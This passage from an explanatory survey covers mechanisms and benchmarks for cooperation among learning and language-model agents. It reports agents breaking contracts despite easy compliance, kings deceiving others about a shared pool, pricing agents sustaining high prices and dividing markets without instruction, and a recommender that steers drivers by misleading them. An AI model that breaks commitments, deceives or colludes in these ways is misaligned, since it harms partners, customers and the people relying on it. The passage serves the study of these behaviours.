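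Agents that can read each other's code can in principle guarantee each of them at least the payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. In the choice of standards, this minimum is 3 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. The argument that each agent would choose this guarantee on its own assumes that the other won't respond by bargaining harder. The researchers who developed the argument have since acknowledged a flaw in that step, which they hope to repair.

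Even if the guarantee holds, it protects against disaster but does not ensure the highest total. A minimum of (3, 2) adds up to 5, less than the 7 from settling on the worse standard. In keep-or-yield, the minimum is (1, 1), below what the agents already have, and no safe improvement on (4, 1) exists. These agreements keep the original division of advantage and remove only waste that hurts everyone.

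### Learning rules that find the highest total

A designer who can program the agents but doesn't know their payoffs can also use the learning rule from *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011). Under this rule, each agent responds only to its own payoffs and never communicates. Marden, Young and Pao prove that, in games with generic payoffs, agents that follow the rule play the outcome with the highest total payoff most of the time.

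Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent mostly repeats its current action. A discontent agent tries actions at random, and after receiving a payoff $u_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u_i}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The chance that all $n$ agents settle on the same outcome at once is the product

$$\prod_i \varepsilon^{1-u_i} = \varepsilon^{\,n - \sum_i u_i},$$

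which depends on their payoffs only through the sum. The agents therefore maximise total welfare although none of them ever observes it. The proof needs the agents to be *interdependent*: whatever everyone is doing, any group must be able to change the payoff of somebody outside it. Otherwise a discontent agent may be unable to disturb the others. Keep-or-yield narrowly fails this test, because agent 2 gets 1 from the small job whatever agent 1 does, but a tiny change in one payoff would fix that. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the result to games in which random disturbances affect the payoffs.

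The rule can be extremely slow. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, ran it on a game with ten agents, each with two actions. Even with the best value of $\varepsilon$ they tried, it spent almost no time at the optimum in $10^{10}$ steps, and average welfare stayed about 11% below the maximum.

Their alternative lets each agent broadcast one bit per round. For a fixed number of rounds, the agents choose actions at random, and each then signals "satisfied" with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u_i}$. Whenever everyone signals satisfaction, each agent adds a point to the action it has just taken. At the end, each agent commits to the action with the most points. In keep-or-yield, with payoffs divided by 13 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, everyone signals satisfaction 1% of the time at the best outcome, (Yield, Large), and about 0.06% of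 the time at the old equilibrium, (Keep, Small). Over 4,000 rounds, the expected number of joint signals is about ten at the best outcome and less than one at the old equilibrium.

Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the welfare lost through exploration and mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof requires a single best outcome and an $\varepsilon$ that is small enough given the margin between the best and second-best totals. The guarantee is very conservative. For a run of 100 million rounds of keep-or-yield with these numbers, their formula gives about 13 million rounds of exploration.

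Both rules assume that the agents obey. A selfish agent 1 would still keep the machine regardless of the points, and it could skew the count by signalling satisfaction only when it had kept the machine. Like the team reward, these rules suit a designer who controls all the agents, with the advantage that the designer needn't know the payoff table.

### Steering drivers with recommendations

Recommendations can also influence agents that learn selfishly and imperfectly. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, study a road network with two outer routes and a shortcut. Each outer route has one stretch that always takes 1 unit of time and another whose travel time equals the fraction of drivers on it. The shortcut links the two stretches that can become congested. If everyone takes the shortcut, each trip takes 2 units and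 nobody gains by switching. If the drivers split evenly between the outer routes, each trip takes 1.5 units. This is *Braess's paradox*, in which an extra road makes every trip slower.

Perfectly rational drivers would ignore any advice here, because in games with a very large number of drivers the correlated equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria. But the simulated drivers use *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. They keep separate estimates for each signal the recommender might send, and usually take the route that looks best under the current signal. The recommender can see everybody's estimates. It sends some drivers signals under which an outer route currently looks best, and sends others signals that will worsen their estimate of the shortcut. The signals can be meaningless, such as colours, but they have to vary, because a driver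 who always receives the same signal learns as if there were none.

Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 to 900 drivers with 3 to 93 signals, running each setting 40 times for 10,000 steps. Without recommendations, the drivers did better than the equilibrium but didn't reach the optimum. Random recommendations were worse than none. The designed recommendations did about as well as none with 3 signals, but with 93 they brought the average trip very close to 1.5. With more signals, the recommender is more likely to find one that makes a driver choose the intended route.

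The method works by misleading drivers about the shortcut, and a platform could use the same technique to raise its profits as easily as to improve drivers' welfare. In further tests with one signal for each route, the recommender that achieved the largest cut in travel times often recommended routes that drivers had learned not to take. Another version gave advice that drivers would follow whenever possible, but it usually reduced travel times less. No real recommender knows every driver's estimates, and Carissimo and colleagues suspect that learners whose average regret shrinks to zero could not be steered this way, although payments can steer them.

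## What experiments with language-model agents show

Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain cooperation in theory, but agents still have to work out how to use them. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models can. Their benchmark, CoopEval, has models play four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs given earlier.
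- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute. Contributing costs a player 1/2 and gives each of the others 1/2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the investor's partner keeps everything, the payoffs are 0 and 20.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Undercutting leads to 2 each, although 5 each is possible.

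The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. In most settings, every combination of models played three times.

In the repetition and reputation mechanisms, another round followed with probability 0.8, and agents saw up to three past rounds. In the mediator and contract mechanisms, each agent wrote a proposal and then voted for all the proposals it approved of. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract mechanism, whether to sign the winning contract.

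The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, longer records** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
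| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Repetition worked about as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but far less well in the other two games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of those two games.

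Reputation records worked surprisingly badly. The longer records, which also covered the partner's past partners, reduced cooperation, even though in theory they let agents distinguish justified punishment from selfish defection. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

With mediators and contracts, one good proposal can be enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did. Mediation scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

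But contracts can also hinder cooperation. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues ran Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is already an equilibrium and the players only have to choose it. Contracts were the only mechanism that didn't solve this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, possibly because they were too complicated for these models.

### Why selection raises the scores

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users switching to models that score better. All six models start with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, models with above-average payoffs gain share and the rest lose it. The models do not learn, so only their shares change.

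Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.87. As GPT-4o's share shrank, the remaining models mostly met partners that also delegated, and the average rose to 1. Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02, because the other models exploited GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and drove it out.

This is good evidence that the mechanisms reward cooperation, at least among these six models. It doesn't show that cooperation would last if a new model that was better at exploiting the others were added, because selection can only spread behaviour that one of the six already has.

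### Who gained from the contracts

Scores under contracts averaged 0.80 but varied widely between models. Gemini averaged 1.14 without reasoning and 1.06 with it, GPT-5.2 0.83, Qwen 0.78, Claude 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A score above 1 means a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated without payments, so part of its payoff came at the expense of others.

The most extreme case was the public goods game, where Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have received from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. With only three repetitions, the margin of error on Claude's average is 0.62, so a few bad contracts could explain the loss.

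Averaged over the four games, every model still did better with contracts than with no mechanism, by amounts ranging from about 0.45 for Claude to 1.0 for Gemini without reasoning. A company choosing an agent would care about this difference between models, even though it matters little for total welfare.

### What these games leave out

In all four dilemmas, full cooperation gives every player more than the equilibrium does, and no outcome has a higher total, though in the trust game the outcome with payoffs of 0 and 20 has the same total. A mechanism that gets everyone to cooperate therefore raises total welfare to its maximum, and no player has a reason to oppose it.

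Keep-or-yield would be a harder test than the four dilemmas, because only contracts could win agent 1's consent. CoopEval's existing procedure for proposing and voting on contracts would work for it unchanged, and would show whether agent 2 offers enough and whether agent 1 accepts, which the four dilemmas cannot show.

Other tests have the same gap. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) scores total welfare directly, on a scale from the lowest possible total to the highest. But in its public goods game, the highest total again requires everyone to cooperate.

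The 2024 Concordia Contest used richer situations, described in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams whose agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes, negotiated an alliance between villages and chose pubs with friends. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they differed only in the software around it. On a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, the average was 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" baseline. The agents did worst when they had to persuade others, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour.

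The organisers built most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone. They did this partly to avoid comparing one agent's welfare with another's. This design makes the scores easier to interpret, but leaves out cases in which some agent has to lose for total welfare to rise.

### Agents with unequal power

GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language models share a resource such as a fishery, gives every agent the same role. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adds an agent with more power. Four agents share a pool of 120 for up to 12 rounds. An agent that takes $z_i$ in a round receives

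$$\frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\Big(120 - \sum_j z_j\Big)$$

when the pool is full. What remains then doubles, up to a limit of 120, but if less than 12 remains the pool is gone for good. Three "peasants" can take up to 30 each. A "king" then sees what they took and can take everything that is left.

A single round, like keep-or-yield, has a Pareto-efficient outcome with a low total. If nobody takes anything, each agent gets 30, for a total of 120. If the peasants take nothing and the king takes everything, the king gets 40 and the others get 0. That outcome is Pareto-efficient because the king can't get more than 40, but its total is a third of the best. It isn't an equilibrium, though, because peasants who expected it would take 30 each first, and everyone would end up with 10, which is inefficient.

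Over 12 rounds, most of the conflict disappears. A king that takes everything in the first round gets 40 and ends the game. If the peasants take nothing, a king that waits until the last round gets 30 in each of the first 11 rounds and 40 in the last, for a total of 370. In the runs that lasted to the end, kings played by GPT-4o and o3 roughly followed this pattern, taking little at first and a large share in the final round.

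Most kings didn't wait in Borah's tests of eleven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3). Adding a king reduced the pool's survival rate across runs by 73% on average, and by 87% if the king could also lie about the pool's size. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool alive in all five of their runs with a truthful king.

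With GPT-5, four equal agents earned an average of 925 in total, or about 231 each. With a king, all four together earned 185, so even the king got less than an equal share of 925. The models could do the arithmetic, since GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, yet its pools collapsed almost immediately once there was a king.

These collapses are mostly failures to find a mutual gain, as in CoopEval, although unequal power causes them. Only the final round has a conflict like the one in keep-or-yield.

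Wyse and colleagues come closer with the board game described earlier, in which breakable promises never left both agents better off on the unequal boards, where only one agent needs help. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Llama 4 and two of Qwen3. They also let the agents sign software-enforced contracts before play, listing the squares each would pay for on the other's behalf. With these contracts, total reward across all boards rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

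On the unequal boards, the dependent agent's reward was 68% higher with these contracts, while the independent agent's didn't change significantly. The contracts therefore raised the total reward but gave the independent agent little reason to sign. In nearly half of the contracts on these boards, both agents covered the same number of squares, although the independent agent could have asked for more.

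Another type of contract let agents promise each other side payments of points, to be made at the end of the game. Being in the stronger position mattered more under these contracts. Independent agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out ahead by an average of 7.4 promised points. In 39% of the unequal games, the contract gave points to only one of the two agents.

### Contracts that agents have to keep

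CoopEval's contracts take effect automatically, but real agents may have to carry theirs out. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), agents acting as a customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract and then performed it over several simulated weeks, with uncertain prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. When there was little uncertainty, the agents wrote contracts that benefited both sides. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairs of models did so, and a simple rule-based negotiator outperformed them. The agents rarely added clauses about what to do if something went wrong unless instructed to.

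The agents also broke their contracts in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when their partners kept theirs and compliance was easy. Instructions not to cheat, or penalties for cheating, reduced this to 2.8% to 13.1%. They also reduced the agents' own payoffs, so a company that wants its agent to earn as much as possible may prefer to omit such instructions. CoopEval's 0.80 for contracts is therefore best read as a result for reliably enforced contracts.

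Bargaining benchmarks that score only one side can't show whether total welfare rose. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tests 13 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal 99.9% of the time when one was worthwhile but secured only 0.52 of the available surplus, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference could have gone to the other side or to nobody.

### Choosing which model to send

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agents, made before any negotiation, as a game in its own right. Each company picks a model, and its payoff depends on what the others pick. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that platforms should intervene at this stage.

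The evidence comes from an existing collection of bargaining games between 13 models. Alice and Bob each choose a model, and their payoffs are the average results for that pair across many kinds of negotiation. In the game's only equilibrium, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073.

Madmon and Tennenholtz calculate the effects of two interventions. If the platform allowed only Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, total welfare would rise by about 11%. If it also allowed Gemini 1.5 Flash, there would be another equilibrium, in which both sides choose that model and total welfare is lower than with no restriction. The second intervention recommends pairs of models drawn at random from a chosen distribution and gives vouchers to those who follow the recommendation. It would raise total welfare by about 30%, to 0.095, with vouchers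 that cost about a tenth of the original total.

These results are calculated from a payoff table, and nobody has offered the vouchers to real companies. The models in the equilibrium are also several generations old, and adding a single new model could change the result, as Gemini 1.5 Flash does.

One of Madmon and Tennenholtz's invented examples is closer to the case of an efficient outcome with a low total. Two companies reach an equilibrium with payoffs of (3.90, 3.90). The platform then bans a tool that helps the second company bargain, and the payoffs become (4.62, 3.85). The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the game, but the second company loses 0.05. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that such losses raise a question of fairness. They suggest that a platform could require that nobody lose, or subtract a penalty from its objective when somebody does. Requiring that nobody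 lose would rule out this ban unless the first company compensated the second.

### Prices that suit the sellers

Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms that help agents cooperate could also help them collude against everyone else. Pricing experiments show that agents can reach high prices even without contracts or mediators, much like the two sellers in the earlier example.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether pricing agents built on language models would charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they claim to have run the first such experiments. Their agents sustained high prices in markets where the sellers' products differed.

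*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests a market where high prices should be much harder to sustain, because both sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets all the sales. Most ordinary learning algorithms end up close to the competitive price in this market, although some need millions of rounds. Language models did so only in some set-ups. They kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round, but moved towards the competitive price when they saw a summary of past results and set probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds.

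When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two kinds of set-up, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed well above cost. They conclude that competition authorities need to examine how a company deploys its pricing agent, as well as the model and the prompt.

In this market the sellers' joint profit rises in proportion to the price, which implies that buyers purchase the same amount at every price. A higher price therefore moves money from buyers to sellers without lowering total welfare. Total welfare falls in markets where higher prices make some buyers stop buying, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can sustain high prices than of how much those prices reduce welfare.

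Firms can limit competition by dividing markets as well as by coordinating prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms that sold several goods divided the markets between them without communicating. It also describes platforms and sellers that harm customers without any agreement, because each separately learns to exploit the biases of the customers' shopping agents.

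Most of these studies pair identical or nearly identical agents, which may make high prices look more stable than they would be in practice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. An agent that cares less about future profit has more to gain from undercutting its rival today.

### How reliable the simulations are

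A simulated market can produce precise-looking welfare figures even if its agents don't behave as the experiment requires. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), rules for sellers seemed to raise welfare considerably. But the result depended largely on the software and prompts around the models, and stronger profit incentives didn't consistently lead to more profit. With scripted sellers, whose behaviour was known exactly, the rules raised welfare only if sellers could make money in a way that destroyed value. Otherwise the rules moved welfare from one side of the market to the other or reduced it.

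The age of the models also matters, since the newest ones in CoopEval, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025. Without a mechanism, the newer models in CoopEval defected more than GPT-4o, so it would be risky to assume that later models will cooperate without one. The bargaining tests by Erdogan and colleagues described earlier included newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.
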